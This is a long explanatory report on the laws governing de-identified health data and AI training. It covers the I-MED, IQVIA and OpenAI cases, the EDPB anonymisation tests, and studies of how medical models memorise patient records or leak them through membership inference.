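I-MED, Australia's largest network of radiology clinics, set up Annalise.ai as a joint venture with the AI company Harrison.ai. Between April 2020 and January 2022, I-MED gave Annalise.ai just under 30 million patient studies and a similar number of written reports. A study is a complete imaging session and may contain several images. The data included X-rays, CT scans and ultrasounds. Annalise.ai's tool for reading chest X-rays was trained on more than 800,000 images, according to InnovationAus' *Privacy regulator clears I-MED over consent-free sharing with AI startup*.

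I-MED did not tell the patients or ask for their consent. Press reports in September 2024 led the national privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), to make inquiries. Under Australia's Privacy Act, an organisation that holds health information may use it for a second purpose only if that purpose is directly related to the first, the patient consents, or another exception applies. I-MED argued that these limits did not apply because the scans were no longer personal information.

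OAIC's *Report into preliminary inquiries of I-MED* describes how I-MED separated the records from its main database and searched them with text recognition software. I-MED replaced names, addresses and patient numbers with codes produced by a hash function. It also shifted dates at random within a range of years, grouped unusual values with others, and redacted text in the scans and near their edges. The contract prohibited Annalise.ai from making patients identifiable or passing the data on, and required it to store the data securely.

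Annalise.ai found what the OAIC calls "a very small number" of cases in which de-identification had not removed all personal information, and reported them to I-MED. The companies then deleted or de-identified the material. OAIC staff examined samples of the scans and other data and found nothing that identified anyone.

The commissioner, Carly Kind, closed the matter on 31 July 2025. The test in Australian law is whether a person is "reasonably identifiable", and information does not meet it if identification is so impractical that it almost certainly will not happen. Kind accepted that some risk remained but found it low enough, and considered the errors minor and properly handled. The OAIC added that it was not endorsing I-MED's practices and could still open an investigation.

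The decision is reasonable for the scans, given the contract and the precautions, but the evidence on errors is weaker. The report gives no error rate, the examples came from the company that received the data, and a check of samples could easily miss a rare failure among almost 30 million studies. Even so, the Australian regulator examined whether the de-identification had worked without requiring a patient to prove an injury first.

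### Free text, images and long histories

Safe Harbor works best on a table with labelled columns, where a hospital can delete the column headed "telephone number". In doctors' notes, the same information may appear anywhere. HHS requires hospitals to remove a listed identifier wherever they can recognise it, but allows "Newark, NJ" to stay if nobody can tell whether it is the patient's address.

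Notes also contain identifying details that are not on Safe Harbor's list. Software may remove a patient's name but leave the sentence "her husband coached the team that won the state final". Safe Harbor requires the hospital to remove that sentence only if it actually knows that the sentence could identify her, and a hospital that releases a million notes will not have read them all. HHS treats some risks as so obvious that the hospital must have recognised them, but most such sentences will not meet that test. The University of Chicago's informatics officer said at a 2017 conference that anonymising notes meant changing some details, such as age, and redacting others. Waxler and colleagues avoided the problem by training Comet only on coded data, though they suggest adding notes and images in future.

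Once the text is removed, a chest X-ray is easier to protect than a head scan, because a stranger would usually need a second, named image of the same chest to match it. A CT scan of the head records the surface of the face, which software can turn into a recognisable picture. Safe Harbor covers full-face photographs and "any comparable images", but it is not obvious whether a scan counts as one before somebody has reconstructed the face.

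I-MED could scramble its dates over several years because detecting a collapsed lung on a scan does not depend on when the scan was taken. A model of medical histories does depend on timing, so Epic shifts all of a patient's dates by the same number of days, which preserves the intervals between them. If a woman saw her doctor on 3 March, 20 March and 7 June, her visits remain 17 and 79 days apart in the de-identified version. A former husband who remembers the dates, or a company with her location history, could look for that pattern. Each additional date they know reduces the number of patients who match.

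HHS considers clinical details a lower risk than a date of birth because few people can look them up alongside a name. This is sensible when the likely intruder is a stranger with a voter register, but less so when it is a relative, an employer or a company that tracks phones. An expert can take account of such recipients and require a closed system like Cosmos, which the former husband would need access to before he could search for the woman's record. Safe Harbor has no equivalent step. It would reduce the dates of her visits to years, which prevents a search by the intervals between them, but it does not limit how many diagnoses and operations her record may contain, and a long enough list can be as distinctive as the dates.

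## The IQVIA fines: when health records count as anonymous

If an American hospital deletes a fixed list of identifiers from its records, federal privacy law can stop applying to them. The GDPR has no such list, so a European company that calls its records anonymous must be able to show that nobody is reasonably likely to identify a patient from them. In 2026, the French and Italian data protection authorities decided that IQVIA, an American health data company, had failed this test. France's CNIL fined IQVIA's French subsidiary €5 million in May, and Italy's Garante fined the Italian subsidiary €7 million in September.

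### What IQVIA held about French patients

IQVIA studies diseases and treatments, both for itself and for drug companies. In France it uses two databases for this work, which CNIL's *Health data* (2026) calls warehouses. The CNIL authorised LRX in 2018 and EMR in 2021. About 14,000 pharmacies supply data to LRX, and several thousand doctors supply data to EMR. Both databases hold each patient's year of birth, sex and prescriptions, along with information about the patient's doctor. EMR also holds marital status, number of children, socioeconomic status, diagnoses, symptoms, allergies, weight, height, pulse, vaccinations, tests and sick leave.

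Neither warehouse identifies patients by name. PPC Land's *CNIL fines IQVIA €5M for health data warehouse breaches* (2026) describes how LRX replaces their identities with codes. A module in the pharmacy's software runs the customer's national health identifier through a hash function, which always gives the same output for the same input but is hard to reverse. Two outside bodies then transform the code in turn before the record reaches IQVIA.

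Because the same person always gets the same code, IQVIA can link a prescription from 2019 to one from 2024. Researchers need this to study treatment over time, but it also makes patients easier to identify. Suppose a group of neighbouring pharmacies serves 24,000 people, spread evenly over 80 years of birth and two sexes. About 150 of them share any given patient's year of birth and sex. If one in ten of those collected a certain medicine in March, anyone who knows the patient did so is left with 15 candidates. If one in ten of the 15 collected another medicine in June, knowing about that purchase too leaves only one or two. Without a persistent code, nobody could tell that the two purchases belonged to the same person.

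The case matters to AI developers because Foresight and Epic's Comet were trained on records of the same kind. If such records are personal data, the GDPR applies even to a developer that never sees patients' names. The CNIL did not accuse IQVIA of training AI models on the warehouses, though in a memorandum to the Italian parliament, IQVIA (2025) described itself as a leader in combining health data with AI methods.

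### Why the claim of anonymity failed in France

The CNIL inspected IQVIA and several pharmacies in 2021, after a television report about the company. For the next four years IQVIA did not dispute that the records were personal data. It had treated them as personal data when it applied for both authorisations, and in April 2025 it obtained another authorisation for a further warehouse (CNIL's *Délibération n° 2025-036 du 3 avril 2025* (2025)). IQVIA told customers on a poster for pharmacies that the LRX data were pseudonymised and did not allow them to be identified.

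On 7 October 2025, nine days before a scheduled hearing, IQVIA filed a new argument based on *EDPS v SRB*, which the Court of Justice had decided a month earlier. The Court had ruled that coded data can be anonymous for a holder who has no reasonable way to identify anyone. IQVIA said this applied to it because it could identify patients only by impractical or unlawful means. The CNIL postponed the hearing to March 2026 and then rejected the argument.

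One of its reasons was that IQVIA had set the specifications for the pharmacy module and designed the whole coding process, rather than merely receiving coded records. This reason is not conclusive by itself, since a company can design a process it cannot reverse. But IQVIA's role did make it the controller when the module read an identifiable record in the pharmacy, so the GDPR applied to that step whether or not the data in the finished warehouse were anonymous.

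The CNIL's rapporteur, the official who prepares the case against a company, supplied better evidence. Members of an open Facebook group for people with spinal muscular atrophy, a rare disease that weakens the muscles, had posted details such as their names, their prescriptions, and when and where they had received care. LRX records each patient's sex, year of birth and location to within a cluster of nine pharmacies. Using only an ordinary internet connection, the rapporteur showed that someone could match a group member to a patient in LRX within minutes.

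The CNIL held that if anyone can identify a single person by reasonable means, the whole dataset is personal data. The EDPB takes the same view in its draft guidelines on anonymisation, unless the holder separates the risky records from the rest. IQVIA could object that this patient chose to publish the details, and that most of the 20 million people in LRX have published no such details. The rule is demanding for such a large database, but a more lenient one would leave people with rare diseases unprotected because other patients are harder to identify.

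The CNIL concluded that coding had only reduced the risk of matching records to people, according to Charles Russell Speechlys' *First Sanction Against a Health Data Warehouse Controller*. The law does not require eliminating that risk, but the likelihood of identification must be insignificant, and it is not when a match takes minutes. The Court of Justice uses this standard, and Conseil d'État (2026), France's highest administrative court, applied it in February in a case about similar databases.

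In that earlier case the CNIL had fined several companies, including Cegedim Santé, which makes software for doctors. law.co.il's *France's High Court Clarifies the Boundary Between Pseudonymization and Anonymization* (2026) reports that the CNIL had identified patients and their illnesses using a standard spreadsheet program and the companies' own list of codes. The companies asked the French court to refer the criteria for anonymity to the Court of Justice (Inside Privacy's *France's Highest Administrative Court Upholds CNIL's Standard on Anonymization*). The French court upheld the fines without a referral, so the Court of Justice did not apply its own test to a commercial health database.

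### What followed once the records were personal data

The CNIL visited four Paris pharmacies that supplied LRX and found that none of them told customers about IQVIA. IQVIA had left this to the pharmacists but, as controller, remained responsible. A French company may reuse health data for a study without a specific authorisation if it follows a published methodology, which requires each patient to have already been notified individually. IQVIA's own studies were therefore not legally authorised insofar as they used data from those four pharmacies.

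A developer that trained a model on such a data warehouse could have the same problem, and it can hardly check what thousands of pharmacists have told their customers.

The CNIL also objected that the module extracted records at about 4,000 pharmacies that had refused to take part, leaving an intermediary to filter out those records afterwards. IQVIA had no system for detecting unusual use of the records by authorised staff. An employee who knew a little about a relative could have reconstructed that person's full treatment history without setting off an alert. IQVIA had fixed the security failures by March 2026. The CNIL gave it six months to correct most of the remaining problems, with a penalty of €10,000 for each day of delay.

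### The Italian decision

The Garante's decision of 23 September 2026 concerned the records of about one million patients of 800 family doctors. According to EDPB's *Italian DPA fines IQVIA EUR 7 000 000 for unlawful processing*, the Garante found the same weakness as the CNIL did: each patient had a persistent code attached to diagnoses, prescriptions, examinations and location data. The coding had also failed in places, so the database directly identified about 3,370 people, roughly one patient in 300, and contained health data on most of them.

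IQVIA designed the extraction and paid for it. Rijo (2026) explains in *Italy fines IQVIA €7M over health data of 1M patients* that each doctor received free practice software, and that an add-on IQVIA had commissioned copied patient records from it. The Garante held IQVIA responsible from the moment the records left the doctor's computer. The doctors stopped sending data in 2023, but IQVIA kept using the data it already had for some studies.

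To continue, IQVIA must find a legal basis, inform the patients and assess the risks to them within 120 days. Otherwise the doctors must anonymise the records independently of the company. This would keep identifiable records from IQVIA, but few family doctors could judge whether a stranger might recognise a patient from ten years of prescriptions. IQVIA has reserved the right to appeal (Quotidiano Sanità's *La replica di Iqvia* (2026)).

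### EDPS v SRB

The judgment IQVIA relied on, case C-413/23 P of 4 September 2025, arose from the failure of Spain's Banco Popular. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that deals with failing banks, took charge of the bank in 2017 and later invited its former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they deserved compensation. The SRB replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which did not have the key to the codes. Nobody had told the shareholders and creditors that Deloitte would receive their comments, and some of them complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions.

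*The EDPB's draft anonymization guidelines* (Joshi, Brookes and Young, 2026) summarises the Court of Justice as holding that pseudonymised data are not automatically personal data for every recipient. The same comments could be personal data for the SRB, which held the key, and anonymous for Deloitte if it had no reasonable way to identify their writers.

The SRB still lost on the duty to inform. It had argued that it did not need to mention Deloitte if the comments were anonymous to Deloitte. The Court disagreed because a controller must disclose recipients when it collects the data, and at that time the comments were personal data for the SRB, whether or not Deloitte could later identify the people who wrote them.

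A hospital that plans, when it takes X-rays, to send coded copies to an independent research institute must likewise tell patients about the institute, even if nobody there could identify them. The patients then know where their images are going, but they have no GDPR rights against the institute if the images are anonymous in its hands.

Records can also be personal data for a recipient that cannot identify the patients itself, if it passes them on. In the EDPB's reading of the judgment, if the institute is likely to give the images to a company that may be able to identify the patients, the images are personal data for the company and, indirectly, for the institute.

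### Whose means count

The EDPB based its draft guidelines of July 2026 on this judgment. Under them, a controller first works out for whom the data are meant to be anonymous and who else might get hold of them. If it publishes the data, it has to consider investigative journalists. If it keeps them on a secure server, it still has to consider dishonest employees and hackers.

The controller then considers whether any of these people could distinguish one patient from the others and treat that patient differently, with or without learning the patient's name. For example, an advertiser that recognises the same phone on several websites has identified its owner, even if it knows the owner only by a code.

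The Court of Justice excludes means of identification that are illegal, impossible or take disproportionate effort. The Board would still count an illegal method if there is concrete evidence that people might use it, for instance because nobody enforces the ban. Hiring a specialist is a reasonable means, so a company cannot call data anonymous just because its own staff lack the skill to identify people. The Board also warns against assuming that nobody would want to identify a patient, since motives change and identification can happen by accident. It expects AI agents to make identification cheaper and faster.

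A contractual promise carries less weight than a legal prohibition. The Board's draft would let such a promise supplement technical safeguards but not replace them. Google's promise to the University of Chicago not to identify patients would therefore carry less weight under the draft than it did in the American appeals court.

Controllers can apply the test in two ways. Under the contextual approach, which is the legal standard, they assess separately what each possible holder of the data could do. They may overlook somebody's means of identifying patients and wrongly conclude that the data are anonymous. Under the simplified approach, they ignore the differences between holders and ask whether anyone could identify a patient. This may lead them to protect data that are already anonymous. The Board suggests starting with the simplified approach and turning to the contextual one if a risk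 appears. Failing the simplified approach does not prove that a controller has broken the law.

### Six patients and three criteria

Under either approach, the controller checks the data against three criteria. Imagine a clinic that has deleted the names from this table and wants to give it to a developer:

| Row | Year of birth | Sex | Area | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1958 | F | North | Diabetes |
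| 2 | 1958 | F | North | Diabetes |
| 3 | 1971 | M | North | Asthma |
| 4 | 1971 | M | North | Asthma |
| 5 | 1971 | M | North | Epilepsy |
| 6 | 1990 | F | South | Spinal muscular atrophy |

The data meet No Record Isolation if no combination of values belongs to only one person. Rows 1 and 2 are identical, and so are rows 3 and 4, but rows 5 and 6 are each unique. The clinic could hide the man in row 5 by changing the diagnosis of all three men to "long-term illness". This would make the table less useful for training, and row 6 would still be unique because it contains the only woman born in 1990.

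Real medical histories are much harder to anonymise. LexBlog's *EDPB Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) warns that detailed clinical and genomic profiles are especially likely to fail this criterion.

William Fry's *The EDPB's Anonymisation Standard* explains that data meet the No Linkage criterion if nobody can link a record, with certainty or high likelihood, to a record about the same person in a different dataset. If a woman born in 1990 who lives in the south writes about her spinal muscular atrophy on a public page that gives her name, a reader could match her post to row 6 and learn the name that the clinic deleted. A voter list would help less with row 1, because a woman from the north born in 1958 matches row 2 equally well.

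But the table can reveal the two women's illness even if no one can tell them apart. A neighbour who knows one woman's age and that she attended the clinic can conclude that she has diabetes, because both matching patients do. The table therefore fails No Inference, which rules out conclusions that are both specific and meaningful. A conclusion is specific if it concerns one identifiable person. It is meaningful if it could affect that person's rights or interests, depends on the data and does not follow from general knowledge.

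General patterns do not violate the criterion. If a much larger table showed that diabetes is common among women in their sixties, a developer might guess that a woman of that age who had never visited the clinic has diabetes, even though none of the data are about her. This matters for AI because a medical model is supposed to learn such patterns without learning facts about particular patients. The Board would apply the same criterion to trained models and synthetic records.

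### What a failed criterion proves

Data that fail a criterion may still be anonymous, so the controller must check whether the failure would let someone identify a patient. Suppose the clinic gives rows 1 to 5 to a research institute that keeps them on a secure server. The table still has only one man with epilepsy, but the institute's staff do not know him or any of the clinic's other patients. His row may be anonymous for the institute, although it remains personal data for the clinic, which has the original data.

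The Board gives a similar example, in which an institute has deleted its originals and holds only a table of diagnoses. Friends and relatives could recognise a patient in the table if they knew the patient was included. The institute may disregard the risk of recognition by friends and relatives because its security is strong and a leak is very unlikely to reach them. The same reasoning would not work for row 6, since any member of staff could find the woman's public page. If the clinic included her row and the institute did not handle it separately, the whole table would be personal data.

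It is less clear how much a controller gains by meeting all three criteria. Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) notes that in one passage the Board presumes that data meeting the criteria are anonymous, but in another it is more tentative. A company that wants to rely on the criteria in a dispute would need the final guidelines to settle this.

### Permission to anonymise

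Anonymising records counts as processing because it involves working on identifiable data. The EDPB therefore requires a legal basis for it and, for health data, an exception to the ban on processing such data. If anonymising is part of the same activity as the earlier processing and serves the same purpose, the controller can normally rely on its existing legal basis and exception. This probably covers a hospital that anonymises a study's data when the study ends. A hospital that anonymises treatment records to license them to an AI company has a new purpose and must justify it.

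The hospital must also tell patients what it is doing and record how it tested the result. The Board's warning against describing identifiable records as anonymous fits IQVIA. Charles Russell Speechlys report that the company's presentation materials had advertised "20 million anonymized patients tracked over time". However, tracking those patients required the code that helped make them identifiable.

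### Too loose or unworkable

Patients have reason to find the contextual test too loose. When a coded record reaches a holder who cannot identify the patient, she loses her right to object to that holder's use of it or have it erased, though the record is as detailed as before. The holder decides for itself whether the record is anonymous, and often has a commercial reason to conclude that it is. The CNIL, not IQVIA, found the Facebook group, and it began its inspections only after a television report. A holder's conclusion can also go out of date when somebody publishes or leaks a second dataset. The Board calls it good practice to reassess the risk from time to time, but a patient cannot tell whether the holder has done so.

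A stricter test would have drawbacks too. If every theoretical risk counted, the institute with the secure server would have to answer requests from patients whose rows it could not find. digidata's *Anonymisation After SRB* defends the draft for not turning the criteria into a crude checklist on which any imperfection brings data back under the GDPR.

Others doubt that organisations can carry out the test at all. At a meeting the Board held before drafting the guidelines, participants said it was hard to keep an assessment up to date as holders share data, combine them with other datasets or change roles. They also asked who is responsible when no contract connects the parties, and wanted concrete examples for health research (EDPB (2026)). The draft contains such examples, but a hospital must still list the people who might obtain its records and estimate what each knows. The simplified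 approach helps little, because long medical histories will nearly always fail it.

The Board prefers controllers to trace how someone would reach a conclusion about a patient. If they cannot, it suggests producing the data again without the patient's record and checking whether the conclusion still follows. These methods give different results even for the six-row table. Tracing shows that the neighbour learns of the woman's diabetes from the table. But if the clinic deletes her record, row 1, the neighbour reaches the same conclusion from row 2, so the clinic would wrongly infer from the second method that the table reveals nothing about her.

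The European Commission has tried to reduce the uncertainty by amending the definition of personal data in the Digital Omnibus. For long medical histories, the objection that the test is unworkable is less serious than it seems. A developer can avoid having to prove that its records are anonymous by treating them as personal data and seeking permission to use them, as IQVIA did in France until October 2025.

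## Whether a trained model is itself personal data

A developer that has permission to train on patients' records will usually want to sell or share the finished model without asking again. It can do so freely only if the model contains no personal data. If a fracture detector contains personal data, every hospital that installs it is processing the data of the patients whose X-rays trained it. Each hospital then needs a legal basis and may have to answer requests from people it has never treated. Whether a model contains personal data also determines whether it may leave a secure environment of the European Health Data Space.

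A trained model contains parameters, often millions or billions of numbers, rather than a table of patients. Regulators disagree about whether these numbers can still be information about a particular person.

### The EDPB's test

In Opinion 28/2024 the EDPB rejected the idea that a model trained on personal data is always anonymous. Models designed to supply personal data, such as a voice generator tuned to imitate one person, are never anonymous. Any other model is anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood both that someone will extract training data directly from its parameters and that someone will obtain such data by querying it, deliberately or by accident. As with coded records, a regulator considers all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

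Both likelihoods must be insignificant "for any data subject", so it is not enough for a developer to show that the average patient is safe. The assessment also depends on who has access to the model. A hospital that lets only its own staff query a detector has fewer possible attackers to consider than a company that publishes the model's parameters. An output filter does not stop someone who has the parameters, because they can run the model without it.

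The Board expects the developer to document how it chose its sources, removed personal data it did not need, and prevented overfitting. It gives particular weight to techniques such as differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one person's record can change an algorithm's output. The developer should also attack its own model, for instance by trying to make it repeat training text, reconstruct images or reveal whether a given person's record was in the training set. The ratio of training data to parameters is also useful, because a large model trained on few examples has more room to store them.

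Good test results prove only that the model resists the attacks the developer tried. A regulator that is not convinced by the documents can find that the developer has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance, even if nobody has extracted a record from the model.

### Hamburg's argument that nothing is stored

Five months before the opinion, the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection's *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) concluded that language models store no personal data. Its argument starts with how software splits text into tokens, fragments that are usually shorter than a word. The name Mia Müller, for example, becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". Training then makes "ller" likely to follow "Mü" in some contexts and "he" in others (*Mühe* is German for "effort"), but the model does not contain the name itself.

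The Commissioner contrasted these fragments with the IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle numbers that the Court of Justice has treated as personal data. Each of those points to a particular person, but "Mü" and its statistical relations to other fragments do not. On this view, people may demand that a chatbot's output be erased or corrected, but they have no rights over the model. A developer's breach of the law during training also would not make it unlawful for others to use the model. Denmark's regulator had taken a similar view in 2023, comparing a model to a statistical report.

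The argument from fragments would also imply that a printed medical file does not relate to a patient, because none of its individual letters does. The question is whether someone can recover the information from the way the fragments are arranged. The EDPB accepts that information can relate to a person even in a form that only software can read.

Hamburg also argues, more convincingly, that extracting training data takes expertise, may be illegal in Germany, and requires the original training data to tell memorised facts from invented ones. These obstacles count under the Court of Justice's test of reasonable means, and an illness that a chatbot attributes to a named person may well be invented. But a relative could recognise a true detail without seeing the training data. The effort required also differs greatly between models, so the question should be settled by experiments on individual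 models.

Others disagreed with Hamburg in part or outright. The law firm VISCHER (2024) argued that a language model contains only the few personal data that recur often enough in training for it to memorise them, and that a prompt is needed to retrieve them. Germany's federal data protection commissioner, BfDI (2025), opened a consultation on the premise that models can reproduce personal information verbatim. A California legislator quoted in Bloomberg Tax's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach* found it "fascinating that anyone would contend" that models store no private data.

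### Models that repeat what they were shown

The clearest evidence against Hamburg's position comes from hospital notes. In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025), Li, Qian and colleagues trained language models to diagnose patients from 10,000 Yale New Haven Health System inpatient records, deliberately leaving in names and dates. They gave the models opening passages from those records and compared the continuations with the originals.

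Given openings of 500 tokens, one model, a version of Meta's Llama 3, reproduced at least 30 consecutive tokens of the original in 28% of its continuations. The figure was 7% for the same model before it was trained on the records, so some of the matches are stock phrases that any model could guess. With openings of 50 tokens, the share was only about 2%. The trained model's outputs contained 3,192 pieces of identifying information that Li and colleagues confirmed in the source notes: 2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 locations. A developer could hardly call this model anonymous, although the total is not a count of exposed patients, since a date alone rarely identifies anyone and a name may be that of a doctor who signed a report.

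Removing identifiers before training would have helped only partly. In 200 outputs that overlapped substantially with the notes, the researchers found 30 identifiers that their detection software had missed, and 98 other sensitive details, such as drug use and family relationships. Stopping training early is also only a partial remedy. In a second model, memorisation had already risen markedly by the third or fourth pass through the data, while diagnostic accuracy kept improving until the seventh.

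Image generators can memorise even more. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into an image step by step. In *Unconditional Latent Diffusion Models Memorize Patient Imaging Data*, Dar, Seyfarth and colleagues (2024) trained such models on heart CT scans, knee and brain MRI scans, and chest X-rays. They had each model generate as many images as it had trained on, then used a separate network to find the closest training image to each one. On average, the models reproduced 37.2% of their training images, and 68.7% of the generated images were copies.

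Two experts examined 50 of the supposed X-ray copies, and each decided that six were not copies. They judged most of the others to be copies with small differences, such as a missing vessel. One expert judged only six to be exact apart from changes such as rotation or contrast, and the other only 13. Identifying the patient from a copy would usually take a second, named image, as it would with other de-identified scans.

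Developers can reduce this copying considerably. When Dar and colleagues randomly flipped and slightly rotated the X-rays during training, the share of reproduced images fell from 32.6% to 5.6%, about the same share that their detector wrongly flags among X-rays the model has never seen. But some of the generated images became less sharp. The type of model also matters. *Beware of diffusion models for synthesizing medical images* (2023) compared diffusion models with an older kind of image generator on brain scans and chest X-rays, and found that the diffusion models memorised more, especially from small datasets.

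The results are more reassuring for models that, like Foresight, predict coded medical events. In *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025) tested one trained on MIMIC-IV, a research dataset of American hospital records. They gave it part of a training patient's history, without the codes for a sensitive condition, and generated many possible continuations. They counted the condition as predicted if it appeared in more than 30% of the continuations. Given only the patient's age, the model never reached that threshold. Given 50 codes, it predicted mental illness for 202 patients, and 72% of those predictions were correct.

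A correct prediction does not prove memorisation. The model predicted HIV for a patient with a very low count of a certain immune cell, as a doctor might. Its prediction of alcohol abuse for a 48-year-old is more suspicious, because the prompt included little besides a history of falls. To distinguish memorisation from inference, the researchers changed only the patient's age. If a small change makes the prediction disappear, the model has probably memorised that patient. The two correct predictions they illustrate, of hepatitis C and alcohol abuse, held at similar ages, which suggests that the model learned a general pattern. These tests cover the risk from people who can only send prompts to the model. A developer that publishes the parameters would need further tests to meet the EDPB's first condition.

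### Telling who was in the training data

An attacker may be able to tell that someone's record was used to train a model even if the model reproduces none of it. Models tend to make more confident predictions on their training examples, and membership inference uses that difference. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten, Jungmann and colleagues, 2026) measured the risk for each patient and found that the attack was almost always right for some patients, even where its average success was close to chance. Because the EDPB's test protects each person, a low average success rate would not be enough to make such a model anonymous.

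Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, used the same method to find out which design choices cause the leakage. They trained 200 small classifiers on top of existing image models to recognise disease in chest X-rays. They trained each classifier on a random half of 10,500 patients, with every patient's images used in exactly 100 of the classifiers. They could then compare how a patient's images were scored by the classifiers trained on them and by those that were not.

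An attack score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. With one of the image models, the attack scored 0.694 against a simple linear classifier and 0.907 against a larger neural network trained for 30 passes. The two classifiers recognised disease almost equally well. With the larger network, the share of patients for whom the attack scored at least 0.9 rose from 1.4% to 59.6%. A developer that chose the larger network would have trouble defending it to a regulator, since it exposed far more patients for no gain in accuracy. The figures are an upper estimate, because the image model had already been trained on the same X-ray collection.

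Even a strong attack may leave an attacker unsure whose data trained the model. Against the larger network, the attack identified 12.4% of members while wrongly flagging one non-member in 1,000. If a developer trained on 1,000 of a region's 100,000 X-ray patients, an attack with those rates would flag 124 members and 99 non-members, so only 56% of the people flagged would be members. The attacker would also need the patient's X-ray and the means to train many comparison models. Attacks on language models have been weaker so far. *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models* (2025) found limited but measurable leakage from a model that answers questions about patients.

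Whether it matters that a person's record was in a training set depends on what that reveals about them. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) points out that membership may disclose a diagnosis if the set consists of medical records, but reveals nothing if the set covers the whole population. It is therefore serious to learn that someone's record trained a model at an HIV clinic, but not that it trained Foresight, which used records on almost everyone in England. The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection correctly objects that membership inference does not show that a model stores the record, but anyone who can query the clinic's model can still learn what the patient had kept secret.

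### Why duplicates and rare patients are most exposed

A model is trained to fit its examples. It can fit one image of a healthy wrist among thousands by learning what healthy wrists look like, so leaving that image out would barely change the parameters. If only one patient has a rare bone disease and an unusual metal implant, the model has no general pattern to learn and can fit that patient's image only by encoding its details. Knolle and colleagues found that attacks succeed disproportionately on under-represented groups, including racial minorities and people with less common diseases. Tonekaboni and colleagues recommend extra checks for patients over 85, who make up about 5% of their dataset, because an attacker could more easily identify them from a leaked record.

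Duplicates, by contrast, are exposed because training on each copy adjusts the parameters to fit the same record again. Extra passes through the data have much the same effect. When Dar and colleagues trained a model on 20,000 X-rays, it memorised 17.7% of them after training on each image 3,000 times, but only 5.7% in a much shorter run. Hospital archives contain many near-duplicates because doctors often copy paragraphs from one note to the next. Having many different images of the same patient is less of a problem. Askari and Golnari traced most of the apparent effect to their scoring method, which rates each patient by their most exposed image.

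A developer can delete duplicates with little loss, but if it deletes the rare patients, the model will work poorly for people like them. Hiding patients' age, sex and race does not help much either. When Askari and Golnari removed most of this information from the data their classifiers used, the leakage stayed the same. The Nature audit's researchers advise developers to check the risks for each patient before releasing a model, control access to it, and train with differential privacy, according to TUM (2026), the university where several of them work. But differential privacy also makes models worse for rare patients, because it limits what a model can learn from any one person. If only three people in the data have a disease, the model has to learn nearly everything about it from those three.

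### If the training was unlawful

If a company trained a fracture detector on X-rays without a legal basis, a regulator can fine the company, restrict the processing, or order it to erase the unlawfully used part of the dataset. If erasing only that part is impossible, the EDPB says the regulator may order the company to erase the whole dataset or the model itself. The order must be proportionate, given the risk to patients, the gravity of the breach, the amount of data, and the cost and feasibility of alternatives such as retraining. The EDPB then considers who uses the model afterwards and whether it still contains personal data.

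**The same controller uses a model that contains personal data.** The company that trained the detector also runs it as an online service. If a regulator orders the company to delete the X-rays, it must also stop processing them in the detector. Without such an order, whether the unlawful training makes the service unlawful depends on the case. If the company relies on legitimate interest to run the service, the unlawful training counts against it in the balancing test, partly because patients would not expect their data to end up in the detector.

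**Another controller uses a model that contains personal data.** A clinic buys the detector and runs it on its own computers. The clinic must make appropriate checks, for example on where the X-rays came from and whether a regulator or court has found a breach. How thorough these checks must be depends on the risk to the patients whose X-rays were used to train the detector. The manufacturer's declaration under the AI Act that its product complies with data protection law is relevant but not conclusive. A small clinic could look for a published decision, but it could hardly audit the training data.

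**The company makes the model anonymous before anyone uses it.** If the company can prove that the detector no longer contains personal data, the GDPR does not apply to its operation, and the unlawful training does not make the clinic's use of it unlawful. The clinic still needs a legal basis for processing the new X-rays it feeds in. The regulator may still punish the company for the training.

The last scenario gives developers a reason to make their models anonymous, which protects patients. But it also lets a company break the law, pay a fine and keep the commercial benefit. The Board says regulators may still take corrective measures against the original training, and its list of such measures includes erasing the model. The Board does not make clear how a regulator could justify erasing a model whose later use the GDPR does not cover. Hamburg's view would put the later use of nearly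 every language model outside the GDPR without requiring the developer to prove anything.

### The OpenAI fine and American deletion orders

European regulators have little experience of applying these rules to large models. Italy's Garante fined OpenAI €15 million over ChatGPT in a decision dated 2 November 2024. According to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*, the regulator found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data "without having an adequate legal basis" and had not properly informed people. OpenAI called the decision disproportionate and appealed. The Garante also ordered a six-month public information campaign, but it did not order the deletion of any model.

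The Court of Rome annulled the decision on 18 March 2026 without ruling on whether the training was lawful. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) explains that the Garante no longer had jurisdiction. Under the GDPR, the regulator in the country of a company's main EU establishment leads cross-border cases. Ireland's regulator had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as that establishment in February 2024, nine months before the fine. The Garante argued that the breaches were older, but the court held that it should have handed the pending case to the Irish regulator. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) summarises the enforcement record as one fine, since annulled. The Irish regulator can still take up the allegations.

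The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against unfair and deceptive business practices, has made companies delete models without having to decide whether the models contained personal data. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, a photo storage company it accused of misleading users about face recognition and keeping the photos of people who had deactivated their accounts. Everalbum had to delete the photos from deactivated accounts and the face recognition models it had developed with users' photos. In 2022 WW, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to pay $1.5 million and destroy algorithms derived from data that its weight-loss app for children had collected without parental permission.

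The reasoning is that a company should not profit from data it had no right to use. This closes the gap in the EDPB's last scenario, because anonymising the model would not prevent its deletion. But both cases were settlements over fairly small products. An order to delete a general-purpose model that millions of people rely on would be much harder to justify as proportionate, especially if only a small part of the training data was unlawful.

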